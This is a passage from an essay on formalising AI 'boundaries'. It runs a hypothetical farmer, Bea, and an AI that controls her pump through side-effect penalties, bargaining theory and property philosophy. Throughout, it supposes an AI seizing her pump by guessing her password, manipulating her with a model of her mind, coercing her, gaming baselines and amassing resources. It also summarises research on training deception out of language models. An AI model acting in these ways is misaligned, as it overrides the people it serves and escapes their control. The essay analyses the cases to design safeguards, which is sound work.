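But the trade-off doesn't show that Bea has lost control of her life. She may have no influence over the AI through the valves but still have a great deal over her family, her own field and the local council. She could also obey all morning and renegotiate the schedule in the afternoon, because the limit applies only when the two quantities cover the same pair of intervals.

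The measure also doesn't correspond to authority. Abel and his coauthors point out that an agent's plasticity is zero in a deterministic environment, because the environment could not have gone differently. If the AI stops tossing coins and follows a fixed timetable, it has no measured influence over Bea, even if she obeys every order. Or suppose Bea studies the AI's soil readings and always recommends the same schedule for the same readings, and the AI always adopts it. An observer could predict her advice from the readings, so her measured empowerment is zero, although she is effectively in charge.

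High plasticity isn't a sign of mistreatment either. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) notes that it can reflect beneficial adaptation, and a good student is more plastic than a bad one. It would also be unwise to use these measures to decide whom a norm protects. Abel and his coauthors speculate that a system is an agent only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. A prisoner whose guards ignore everything he does has no empowerment in relation to them. If the norm covered only agents in this sense, and the guards judged whether he was one only from their own dealings with him, he would lose its protection because he was completely powerless.

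### Knowledge that weakens a boundary without crossing it

Plasticity can be measured against a set of environments, which gives the most that any of them could influence Bea, or against a single environment, which gives how much that one does influence her. An AI can bring the actual influence closer to the maximum by learning about her.

Suppose the AI could give Bea any of eight arguments for turning her pump off tonight, and only one would persuade her. If it doesn't know which one, it has a one in eight chance of choosing it. With a good enough model of her, it chooses the right one every time. She is the same person in both cases, and nothing has damaged her boundary.

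This helps explain Lakin's remark, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, that someone whose brain you could scan and simulate would no longer be sovereign from your perspective. The scan would count as exfiltration in Critch's formalism, since information would leave Bea without passing through her actions. But the AI could build its model from her messages, her purchases and years of pump records, all of which she produced by acting. When the AI then uses the model, its arguments reach her through her ears, so neither infiltration nor exfiltration has to rise above zero.

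Predicting someone doesn't automatically mean controlling them. Bea's sister may know exactly how she will react to most things and never take advantage of it. Bea's loss of sovereignty is also relative to the observer, so her other neighbour may still be unable to predict her. But the AI has to decide how to word the messages it sends her every day. Once it can foresee what each wording will make her do, it has to choose among messages whose effects it knows, even if it wants to leave the decision to her.

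### An AI that counts people as part of itself

Some writers hope that a growing self could make people safer. If an agent protects whatever it regards as itself, an AI whose self includes people would protect them too. These writers usually define the self by what the AI identifies with, so it could include Bea without the AI controlling anything she does.

*Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* argues that natural selection will give advanced AIs a drive to survive, and that the danger depends on what they think they are preserving. An AI that identified with its hardware and code would treat people as tools or competitors. One that saw itself as a "striving system" might recognise the same striving in other living things and protect them as kin. The essay recommends training AIs on stories that place humans in their in-group, and rewarding them for the success of others. It also argues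 for preserving diversity, because a varied biosphere would be more likely to survive a catastrophe than a lone machine.

A commenter objected that selection among individual AIs works faster than selection among groups, so humanity could be lost before cooperative AIs prevailed. The essay's author replied that a superintelligence might foresee the benefits and choose to identify with the group from the start. Another commenter questioned whether recognising that other organisms strive leads to regarding them as part of oneself. This seems to be the weaker part of the argument, since a wolf can recognise that a deer is trying to survive without regarding it as part of itself. The insurance argument doesn't depend on that step, but it protects the variety of life more than any particular person, since an AI could preserve that variety and still sacrifice individuals.

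*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes training a language model to reduce the difference between its internal activations on two inputs, one about itself and one about someone else. The researchers trained three models this way, with five random seeds each, and tested every resulting version on 250 examples of a scenario designed to reveal deception. The models deceived much less often after the training.

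That is encouraging evidence about honesty, but honesty is only one part of how people treat themselves. They also put themselves on diets and work through the night to meet deadlines, without needing anyone else's permission. The training target also doesn't determine which representation should change, so a model could reduce the difference by treating others more as it treats itself, or by treating itself more as it treats strangers.

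*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) proposes expanding what an AI cares about. It defines stress as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be, and care as concern for relieving stress. An agent that monitors its own stress could begin to monitor other beings' stress and work to reduce it. The paper's model is the Bodhisattva, who vows to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient life. The paper distinguishes the region an agent can physically affect from the region it cares about. For example, a new Bodhisattva has an unlimited region of care but only ordinary human powers.

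This distinction matters for Bea, because an AI could care about her field without having any access to her pump. But caring also gives the AI a reason to want access. If it treats her dry field as its own problem and knows more about irrigation than she does, it may see running the pump itself as the obvious solution. Wide concern isn't always kind. Doctor and colleagues discuss Māra, a Buddhist devil whose concern also covers everyone, because he wants to prevent awakening wherever there are beings. They argue that the Bodhisattva's concern is still greater, since Māra only wants to keep things as they are.

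### What a body does with its cells

An AI that includes Bea in its self might also stop applying the boundary norm to her. The norm concerns other agents, and she would no longer be another agent, just as her pump stopped being someone else's under the control criterion. Her safety would then depend on how the AI treated its own parts.

Absorption could go well, as it does for the cells of a healthy body. Levin argues that these cells are as selfish as cancer cells, but the self they work for is larger. Doctor and colleagues explain how gap junctions between cells help produce this cooperation. A cell that injures its neighbour receives the effects within seconds, so it can't gain by doing harm. An AI that merely describes Bea as part of itself has no such connection to her. Its designers would have to make her losses count as losses for the AI, and prevent it from later undoing this.

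Even a real connection protects cells mainly from one another, but the body as a whole constantly replaces them. Levin observes that cells maintain organs for much longer than an individual cell lives, especially in tissues with rapid turnover, so the body preserves a pattern rather than particular cells. He gives a similar warning about societies in a passage reproduced on nLab, a collaborative online reference work. He writes that if a society only tries to dissolve its members' identities as far as it can, its goals drift away from theirs, and it can discard them like "shed skin cells". He therefore looks for "optimal binding policies", ways of joining that bring the benefits of a larger self while preserving the freedom and well-being of its members.

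People protect some parts of themselves carefully, such as their eyes, mostly because they can't replace them. An AI might protect Bea for the same reason while it needed her to mend valves, but it would lose that reason once it acquired a robot that could mend them better.

Levin describes cancer as a case of a part leaving the whole. On his account, a cancerous cell has lost contact with the signals that connected it to the body, so its self shrinks to a single cell and it treats everything else as surroundings to exploit. Experiments in tadpoles provide some support for this. Changing the voltage of one group of cells made normal pigment cells metastatic in genetically normal animals. The opposite voltage change stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours.

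These results suggest that doctors might treat some cancers by reconnecting cells instead of killing them. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* adds that embryonic and regenerating tissue can reprogram cancer cells, which may help explain why salamanders resist cancer despite their great ability to regenerate.

Reconnecting a cancer cell to the body would be very good for the patient. But if Bea resigned from the farm and the AI thought of her as one of its cells, it might treat her departure as a malfunction. It could replace her or try to restore the signals that used to keep her working. Restoring the signals might be worse for her, since she left because she wanted to. A cancer cell's departure can kill the body, but a farm can usually survive a resignation, so the AI often couldn't claim self-defence.

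Families show that belonging to a larger whole doesn't have to work this way. Parents may think of a child as part of themselves without thinking another child could take that child's place, and many are glad when the child leaves home. They care about that particular child, and an AI could care about Bea in the same way without counting her as part of itself.

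## Must other agents' boundaries be fixed at a baseline, and at which one?

To judge whether an AI has crossed Bea's boundary, an observer has to compare what happened with a baseline, such as where her boundary stood last spring or how her summer would have gone without the AI. If law or custom defines the boundary that the norm protects, the boundary no longer shifts whenever the AI gains control of something. But laws and customs change, and so do the people they protect, so someone still has to decide which version to use.

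### What goes wrong when the baseline moves

The present moment seems like the natural baseline because it requires no records or arguments about the past. Davidad's example in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* shows its weakness, since his test probably counts walling people into their house as a violation, but not adding more concrete once they are imprisoned.

For example, suppose a model of a woman's ordinary life gives her a 90% chance of being out at noon. The day after the concrete goes up, she is at home, which the model gave a 10% chance, so the result carries about 3.3 bits of surprise. A model that allowed for the concrete would have predicted this with certainty. Davidad's test measures the gap in surprise between the two models, which is zero before the concrete goes up and 3.3 bits after. A second layer of concrete leaves the gap at 3.3 bits, so the test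 doesn't count it.

That verdict makes sense if a stranger built the prison and nobody was about to break through the first layer with a hammer. It is much less comforting if the AI poured the first layer yesterday. Yesterday, an observer could have held the AI responsible for every noon she would miss. Today, that act no longer counts against the AI, and since davidad doesn't count omissions, leaving her inside isn't a violation either.

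A moving baseline also lets small changes accumulate. Suppose a norm lets the AI cut Bea's water each day by up to 1% of the previous day's amount. After a year of 1% cuts, she has about 2.6% of her water left. If the observer had compared each day with the first and allowed a total cut of at most 5%, the AI would have had to stop on the sixth day.

Prediction makes this worse, because forecasts adapt to recent events. A commenter on *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* imagined people entering a closed country so often that it can hardly enforce its immigration laws. Anyone who forecasts from recent months will expect the next illegal entry, so it will hardly count as a prediction error, even though the border has almost stopped working.

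Still, the baseline sometimes has to change. When Bea sells her pump or moves house, her boundary as measured now is immediately correct, while the one recorded last year is out of date. She needs a baseline that updates when she changes her own boundary, but not when the AI tries to change it.

### Five baselines for one pump

Suppose Bea owns and runs a pump on 1 May, the AI gains control of it in June, and in July the AI runs it as it likes. Whether the AI wrongs Bea in July depends on how it gained control and on which baseline is used.

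| Baseline | The AI guessed her password | Bea sold the AI the pump | The AI guessed her password the night before a thief would have taken the pump | The AI guessed her password, but an earlier owner had stolen the pump from Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date (1 May) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present moment, always updated | No | No | No | No |
| What would have happened had the AI done nothing | Yes | Yes, if she wouldn't otherwise have sold | No | Yes |
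| What each party is entitled to | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Historical rule | Yes | No | Yes | No, the AI wrongs Carl |

The entitlement row assumes a legal system that protects innocent buyers of stolen goods once enough years have passed.

A fixed date is hard for an AI to manipulate, since nothing it does in June can change where the pump was on 1 May. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes Davidad's wish to defend the boundaries of "existing sentient beings", which sounds like such a rule, although who counts as existing depends on when one asks. Read strictly, a fixed date would forbid the AI to use a pump it bought after 1 May, and would leave out anyone born after then. It also rewards whoever takes the most beforehand. If an AI learns in March that the valley will record everyone's boundaries on 1 May, it can spend the two months before then collecting pumps, which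 the norm will afterwards protect as its own.

The baseline of what would have happened had the AI done nothing works best when the weather or a third party is to blame. If a drought empties Bea's well, the AI is not at fault under this baseline, whereas a simple comparison with 1 May can't distinguish the drought from a theft. But the AI is also not at fault if it took Bea's pump the night before a thief would have, because she would have had no pump in July anyway. She could fairly reply that the AI has the pump and should return it. The comparison also becomes harder to make as the AI grows. Once it has spent ten years setting water prices and employing half the valley, nobody can say what Bea's July would have been like without it.

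An entitlement baseline sets Bea's boundary around what she ought to have, whoever has it now. Davidad's night watchman AI works partly this way, because its score includes any shortfall in citizens' basic access to natural resources. What Bea is owed doesn't depend on whether someone has guessed her password or when a thief robbed her. But this baseline requires a theory of what people are owed, and everyone has a reason to argue for a generous one. In the discussion of his safety post, Lakin warned that if you let other agents tell you where your boundaries are, you "can get mugged too easily".

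Using existing property law as the baseline is the obvious way to avoid inventing such a theory. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast episode, Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own wouldn't kill humans or steal from them, because this would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to the AIs. If so, a powerful AI would have a selfish reason not to change the baseline. *On Owning Galaxies*, by contrast, describes property rights as "entries in government databases" that always depend on some level of violence and power, and expects AI to overthrow the present system of power.

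The two sides disagree about whether a powerful AI would respect entitlements. That is a separate issue from whether entitlements are what it ought to respect, and a designer who can build a norm into an AI needn't rely on its self-interest. Assadi's argument also requires AIs to regard humans as members of the same system. The episode discusses British settlers in Tasmania, who had secure property among themselves while they took the island from the Aboriginal Tasmanians.

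The historical rule comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which held that people are entitled to what they justly acquired from an unowned state, or received by a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. The only other source of entitlement is the correction of a past injustice. Applied to boundaries, the rule is that a boundary is valid if it came from a valid boundary by permitted steps. A sale is a permitted step and guessing a password isn't, so the pump moves in the first case but not the second, which is close to what Bea needs.

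History also matters to anyone who starts defending boundaries after a seizure. In 2023 davidad wrote that a night watchman should perhaps do nothing but defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". This is humane if it means protecting an invader from torture, but if it also covers land the invader took last week, the night watchman would be defending stolen land.

Very few holdings have a clean history back to the beginning, though, and Nozick said little about how to repair the others. If somebody stole the pump from Carl's family eighty years ago, Bea's honest purchase gives her no right to it. It is also hard to say what makes a first acquisition just. And the historical rule doesn't limit how much an agent can acquire. Carlsmith's paperclip lovers, who slowly outgrow everyone by consensual trade, satisfy it at every step.

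### The same problem in research on side effects

Machine learning researchers came to baselines from a different direction. They wanted an agent that could do a task without breaking things on the way, and nobody can list in advance everything it shouldn't break. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward when the actual state of the world, $s_t$, was worse than a baseline state, $s'_t$, in a particular sense:

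$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states, and $R(x; y)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from state $x$ to state $y$. The formula averages how much harder each state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can never again reach any state in which the vase is whole.

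One study compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

An inaction baseline fixes this by comparing the current world with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start. It fails in another example, where a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for removing it. After collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline world.

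The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues took from Alexander Turner's work on a related penalty, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at this step only. Once the agent has saved the vase, the next comparison starts with the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, the researchers also compared how the world would develop after the action and after inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either case.

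This solved the sushi and vase problems, but it has the same defect as the concrete test, which also compares each action with doing nothing from now on. The agent has no reason to reverse a theft, just as it has no reason to reverse a rescue. After the AI has locked Bea out in June, the baseline in July is a world in which she is already locked out, so the AI gains nothing by letting her back in.

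In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues considered an agent that opens the front door to leave a house, where the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for opening the door, but the vase's breaking then becomes part of the baseline, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. They preferred to compare the agent with a baseline policy followed from the start, and to rely on the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing its own good work. That puts more weight on the reward, which designers often get wrong, but it seems the better choice for a boundary norm because Bea gets her pump back even if the AI returns it only to reduce its penalty.

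The formula has another limitation, whichever baseline the designer chooses, because $R$ measures only what the *agent* can reach. An AI that has taken over Bea's pump can turn it on, turn it off or give it back, so it has lost almost nothing and incurs almost no penalty. To protect Bea, the designer would have to measure what she can reach. Other penalties in this literature also count an agent's gains in power, which limits its growth more directly.

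### What is the default action?

"Doing nothing" is ambiguous. A self-driving car that does nothing on a bend drives off the road, so a sensible baseline is probably to slow down and stop. Choosing a baseline is harder for an AI that already runs part of somebody's life.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues met this difficulty in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), which defines harm by comparing how a person fares under an action with how the same person would have fared under a default action:

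$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big].$$

$U$ is how well things go for the person, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything the agent is uncertain about. The formula counts losses, and one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

In their medical example, half of the patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another drug cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. But half of the patients the second drug kills would have lived without it. If the default is no treatment, the second drug harms 10% of patients and the first harms none.

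Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they give no general method for choosing the default. A commenter who brought their paper into the discussion of boundaries illustrated the problem with a heart attack. Nobody expects a mule farmer to save the victim, so a farmer who fails has done no harm, but a doctor who walks away may have. The formula can give either verdict, depending on what someone has decided to expect of each person.

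Suppose the AI has run Bea's pump for three years by agreement, she has forgotten how to run it herself, and one July the AI stops. If the default is that the AI does nothing, it has caused no harm, but if the default is that it keeps running the pump, it has caused the loss of her whole crop.

Lakin answered the commenter by proposing the missing default. His premise is that relying on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to is unworkable. If Alice can't control Bob, all she can do is mind her own business. The default is therefore "individual sovereignty", to which people add a finite number of limited agreements, such as a contract between a doctor and a patient. On this view, the doctor who walks away from a patient under contract falls below the default, but the mule farmer doesn't.

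The proposal handles Bea's three years well. Replying to the story of an AI that automates the economy and then abandons it, Lakin suggested that someone who makes a promise gives away a piece of themselves, because the other person plans around the promise, and that breaking it is a kind of theft. The AI's agreement with Bea would therefore raise the default from doing nothing to running the pump, at least until the AI had given her fair notice.

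But the premise is about what Alice can't do. It gives one person a good reason to leave another alone, since people have roughly equal power and forcing someone is tiring and often fails. An AI that could reliably control Bob wouldn't have this reason to leave him alone. So the argument for the default weakens as the AI's control grows, although the default might be worth keeping for other reasons.

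Agreement can also be inferred too easily. Some places have laws that require people to rescue strangers in trouble, and Lakin says that everyone "agrees" to these by living there. He uses the word loosely, as his quotation marks show. If living in a place counts as agreeing to its rules, and Bea can't afford to move, an AI that comes to write the valley's rules can obtain her agreement to anything.

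### Somewhere to walk away to

Critch reached the need for a baseline through bargaining theory. When people deal with each other repeatedly, game theory allows an enormous number of stable outcomes, so it predicts very little about which one they will reach. Bargaining theorists narrow the possibilities by adding conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The best-known result is John Nash's, in which two parties choose the outcome that maximises

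$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the parties' utilities under the agreement, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their utilities if negotiation fails. The pair $(d_1, d_2)$ is the disagreement point. Utility has no natural zero, and the disagreement point supplies one, since it fixes what counts as a gain for each side.

Nash's formula treats the disagreement point as constant. Critch observes that in real life it usually isn't, because what happens during a negotiation can change what happens after it fails. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business meeting, the other party may have them arrested instead of just going home. According to Critch, Nash himself recognised this limitation in 1953, three years after he first proposed the formula. In his 1953 version, each party first chooses a threat, and the threats determine the disagreement point.

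Critch proposes using boundaries to keep the point fixed. A constant "walk away price" makes sense only if each party has a safe place to walk away to, which for many people is their home. Norms such as minding one's own business and not threatening to attack people protect that place. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he adds that boundaries suit this role because parties can verify them more easily than each other's preferences.

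An agent that grows before it bargains can move the disagreement point without making any threat. Suppose the AI and Bea could share a new canal, and that with the canal they would earn 100 between them each season. If they fail to agree, she earns 40 from her own pump and the farm that the AI runs earns 20. When both value money at a steady rate, Nash's solution gives each side its fallback plus half of the surplus, so the AI gets

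$$u_{\text{AI}} = \frac{100 + d_{\text{AI}} - d_{\text{Bea}}}{2}.$$

| What the AI does before bargaining | Bea's fallback | AI's fallback | Bea's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Builds its own reservoir | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Lowers the water table under her well | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Threatens damage that would cost her 30 and itself 5 | 10 | 15 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
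| Takes her pump and its earnings | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

In this model, lowering Bea's fallback by one unit helps the AI as much as raising its own by one. The canal brings in 100 in every row. The AI profits from the threat even though it would lose by carrying it out, which it never has to do if Bea signs.

A baseline that holds Bea's fallback at 40 rules out the last three rows but not the reservoir. If the AI kept growing by its own efforts until its fallback reached 60, there would be nothing left to bargain over and Bea would get 40. So a fixed disagreement point guarantees her at least 40, but the AI's honest growth can still reduce her share to that minimum. Whether that is unfair depends on one's view of the canal, but it does not cross her boundary.

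The arithmetic assumes that money is worth about the same to each side however much they have. In the comments on Critch's post, John Wentworth defended a related method that makes this assumption when the stakes are small. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it fails for the bargains that matter most, such as superintelligences dividing up the universe. Unequal needs could make things worse for Bea, because someone close to starving will accept a small share.

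Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, doubted that there is a single boundary to protect. He suggested that if a bargain would violate someone's boundary, the encounter escalates towards conflict, and the parties may then try further bargains, each inside tighter and less comfortable boundaries. Bea might first insist on her pump, then on her well, and eventually only on being left alone in her house. A norm that protected only the last of these would leave the AI free to bargain away the pump and the well.

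States face the same difficulty over war. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes that the leading powers build a superintelligence limited to keeping the peace. A commenter pointed out that countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort, so if the night watchman bans war, much depends on what replaces it as the last resort. For resources on Earth, the commenter thought present property rights without war would be a reasonable fallback. But a country that expected to do better without the night watchman might refuse to let anyone build it.

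### When is a proposal a threat?

Suppose the AI took over Bea's pump last year and has kept it off since. Now it proposes to water her field if she sells it her lower meadow. This sounds like an offer, because accepting would leave her better off than if the AI had said nothing.

Nozick analysed such cases in his essay *Coercion* (1969). A threat leaves someone worse off if they refuse than they would have been in the "normal and expected" course of events, while an offer leaves them better off if they accept. He noticed that "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. His example is an owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since morality forbids the beatings.

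The recipient may also prefer the predicted course to the moral one. A dealer regularly sells drugs to an addict, then announces that he will supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. Morality doesn't require him to supply drugs, but the addict had come to expect them, and Nozick counts the announcement as a threat. He suggests that when the predicted and moral courses differ, the baseline should be whichever one the recipient prefers. For the slave, who prefers a life without beatings, that is the moral course. For the addict, who prefers the usual arrangement, it is the predicted one.

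By this rule the AI is threatening Bea, since she would rather have the pump she is entitled to than the dry field she has learned to expect. An AI that measured its proposals against the present moment would classify the same proposal as generous. With that baseline, an agent could take people's things, rent them back, and describe each rental as an offer.

The rule can also count generosity against the AI. Suppose the AI never touched her pump but has watered her field for years at no charge, and then says it will stop unless she sells the meadow. She prefers the predicted course, so this is a threat too. An AI that wanted to avoid making threats might decide never to help anyone, which would be bad. It could instead say from the start how long its help would last.

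One of Neyman's examples suggests that a norm needs both kinds of expectation. He wants the night watchman to prevent extortion, as when one country tells others that it will publish pictures that offend their religion unless they sign a deal. Many people think a country's citizens are entitled to draw what they like, so publishing the pictures might be acceptable under an entitlement baseline. The pictures are a threat because nobody would have drawn them without a deal to win.

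### Should a boundary stay fixed when circumstances change?

The best-known argument against holding people to old boundaries comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), which is mainly about land taken from indigenous peoples, includes an example similar to Bea's valley. Several groups live on a savanna, each with its own water hole. One group unjustly insists on using another's hole, although its own is full. Then a drought dries up every hole except that one. Waldron argues that this change in circumstances supersedes the injustice, because the owners would now have to share with anyone who needed water, so the intruders are entitled to use the hole.

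Waldron also doubts that courts could restore things to how they would have been without an old injustice. The people who lost land would have chosen freely what to do with it. They might have sold it or gambled it away, and no fact about the past determines which. This is a serious objection to the inaction baseline over long periods, and it gets stronger the more the AI has changed.

If Waldron is right, neither a fixed date nor a purely historical rule is enough, because both would let the owners of the last water hole keep it to themselves while their neighbours died. But as he recognises, wrongdoers who know that claims can lapse have a reason to hang on to what they took. An AI could even cause the drought itself by drilling deeper wells, and then point out that circumstances had changed. So it seems sensible to let changed circumstances move Bea's boundary only if the AI didn't bring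 them about, and to have somebody other than the AI judge whether it did. Even this will be difficult to apply once the AI affects nearly everything that happens in the valley.

Fixing a baseline can also preserve an arrangement that was bad when it began. *How the Gentry Won*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a long contest in property law between "developmental" arguments, which favour new uses of land and limits on the power of large landholders, and "stasis" arguments, which protect existing owners from nuisances and let them decide what happens to their land. It notes that any system of private property protects the status quo to some extent. If a few families owned most of the valley's water on 1 May, an AI that strictly enforced that day's boundaries would protect their holdings, and it might do so far more effectively than human officials could.

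Neyman gives a case in which even a voluntary agreement shouldn't bind later generations. Suppose that in 1700 England had given the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. He thinks people today should treat such a treaty as illegitimate, because the powers of 1700 didn't speak for later generations and didn't know how much they were giving up. A historical rule that requires only that each step be voluntary would uphold the treaty. He also warns against naming the United States and China in the conditions for amending the night watchman's duties, because neither may matter much in a hundred years.

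Some changes, such as the birth and the slow death that a reader of *Part 3a* raised, leave no suitable earlier boundary to return to. A baseline set before the birth gives the child no boundary of its own, and the boundary that suited a dying man when he was forty may keep out the nurse he needs now. In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, another reader asked when a fetus gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia must always violate one if bodily boundaries exist to keep a body alive. These cases need a rule for creating and ending boundaries, which a record of earlier boundaries can't provide.

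The *Part 3a* reader also mentioned two people locked in a closet. Neither can keep the distance that strangers keep in the street, so if the street is the baseline, each violates the other's boundary just by standing there. They will have to work out a new boundary that suits the closet. That seems fair if somebody else locked them in, but if one of them did it, the other can reasonably keep demanding the space they would both have outside.

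## When may an agent take resources that nobody holds?

The choice of baseline matters for things Bea already has, such as her pump. The water under the valley is different, because she has drawn on it for years without owning it or controlling how deep it lies. Suppose the AI never touches her pump but drills deep wells on unclaimed land at the head of the valley. The water table falls, and her pump runs dry.

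In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad judged that destroying a person's food sources almost surely doesn't pierce their boundary. If he is right, draining Bea's well presumably doesn't either. His prediction-error test makes this verdict less strange, because an ordinary model of a human being predicts that someone without food gets hungry, searches for some and eventually starves.

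The positive goals he added, such as clean water, food and a habitable atmosphere, would stop the AI from letting Bea die of thirst. But they only set a minimum, and they don't specify who should control the supply. The AI could drain the aquifer, deliver food and drinking water to every house each morning, and still comply with both the prohibitions and the goals, even though Bea could no longer farm.

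An agent could therefore grow enormously without violating any boundary. After the groundwater, it could take unclaimed minerals, desert sunlight and satellite orbits, and in Critch's terms each step would be one part of the environment acting on another. One commenter on the same post imagined an AI that makes food unaffordable as a distant consequence of its work. The commenter also imagined harm from many agents at once, with a billion AIs each releasing a little toxic gas and together making the planet uninhabitable. Davidad's goal for the atmosphere covers the gas, but only if it applies to all billion systems together.

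Political philosophers have long debated how anyone can come to own something nobody owned before, since taking it may leave less for everyone else. Their theories lead to different conclusions about the wells.

### What labour gives and what it must leave

The most influential theory comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke assumed that God had given the earth to people in common, and wanted to explain how one person could own a piece of it without everyone's agreement. He argued that each man owns his own person, and therefore his labour. When a man takes something out of its natural state, he mixes his labour with it and so makes it his. For example, water running in a fountain belongs to everyone until someone draws it into a pitcher, which makes it his.

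By this reasoning, Bea owns the water in her tank but not the water under her field, so the AI's wells take nothing that she already owns. But Locke thought labour gave ownership at least where there was "enough, and as good left in common for others". He also held that nobody could claim more than they could use before it spoiled. His clearest example is a man who drinks from a river: nobody can complain, because a whole river of the same water is left. The AI could make the same defence if the aquifer were practically bottomless, but not if Bea's pump has run dry.

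Locke was stricter about settled countries such as England, where he wrote that nobody could enclose part of a common without the other commoners' consent, partly because what remained would be less useful to them than the whole had been. A valley where farms have shared groundwater for generations looks more like an English common than a wilderness. Locke's idea of wilderness also calls for caution, because he described parts of America as "vacant" and other land there as waste while discussing the people who lived on it. An AI that relied on a land registry to find unclaimed resources could similarly include ones that people already use.

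Others may also get very little warning before an AI violates the condition. Suppose the valley has 1,000 good sites for wells, everyone else needs 200 of them, and the AI starts with one well and doubles its number every year. After nine years it has 512, which leaves 488. An inspector who checked once a year would have approved every time, but the next doubling would take all the remaining sites.

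### Worse off than what?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick noticed that Locke's condition seems to rule out even the first well. If the last person to take something leaves the next person nothing to take, the last taking isn't allowed. But then the person before left no one anything they were allowed to take, so that taking wasn't allowed either. The same reasoning rules out each earlier taking, back to the first.

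Nozick avoids this by distinguishing between losing the chance to acquire things and losing the free use of something one used before. His own condition, usually called the Lockean proviso, counts only losses of use. Taking an unowned thing doesn't create a permanent property right if it worsens the position of people who can no longer use the thing and the taker doesn't compensate them.

In Nozick's example of the proviso, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Someone who owns one hole among many can't do so either if all the others dry up, even through no fault of his own. Vallentyne (2011) stresses in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* that the proviso is an ongoing limit on ownership rather than a test at the moment of taking. This helps with the inspector's problem, because the AI's title to its earliest wells still depends on how its neighbours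 fare after it drills the last one.

Nozick adds that the case would be different if the owner's hole had survived because of special precautions he took. An AI might claim that it drilled deep as a precaution against drought. That would be a good defence if the drought emptied Bea's well, but not if the AI's drilling did.

Locke's and Nozick's conditions give different results if the AI pipes Bea as much water as her pump used to supply. Nozick's proviso allows this, provided the pipe leaves her no worse off. Locke required that enough be left in common, and water from a pipe that the AI can shut off doesn't seem to count as left in common. He did argue that people who improve land benefit everyone, since a man who gets as much from ten cultivated acres as from a hundred wild ones in effect gives ninety acres to mankind, but this holds only if the man doesn't take the other ninety too.

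What the AI owes Bea also depends on what "worse off" means. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* distinguishes two readings. The undemanding one compares her position with a world in which nobody owns anything. Bea would have no pump and no secure field there, so she might be better off now even with dry crops, in which case the AI would owe her nothing. The demanding reading compares her position with a world that lacks only this holding, in which her pump still works. The AI would then have to compensate her for her entire loss.

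In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick considers too few alternatives. He imagined two people who live off the same land until one of them takes it and hires the other. His example works equally well for groundwater. The table follows Cohen's example, with invented numbers for each side's yearly harvest in tonnes.

| What happens to the groundwater | The AI's farm gets | Bea gets |
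|---|---|---|
| Both go on sharing it | 20 | 20 |
| The AI takes it and hires Bea | 35 | 21 |
| Bea takes it and organises the work as well as the AI | 21 | 35 |
| Bea takes it and organises the work better | 40 | 30 |
| Bea takes it but can't improve the harvest | 20 | 20 |

If only tonnes count, Nozick's proviso permits the AI to take the water because Bea gets 21 tonnes instead of 20. But Bea might have taken the water first and received 35. Cohen asks why she should accept "first come, first served", especially if she held back out of concern for her neighbour. If she is the better organiser, the proviso still permits the AI's taking, even though both sides would do better with her in charge. Counting only tonnes also ignores that Bea now works under someone else's command, which Cohen thinks people who care about liberty should notice.

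The last row is harder for Cohen, because Bea could have done nothing more with the water. He says the taking is justified in that case only if people didn't already own the resource jointly. Under joint ownership, nobody may take a part without a collective decision, just as one co-owner of a house can't wall off a third of it just because the rest is worth more than the other owner's share. Bea could then refuse the AI's offer of 21 tonnes and bargain for more. Cohen complains that Nozick simply assumes resources start out "up for grabs".

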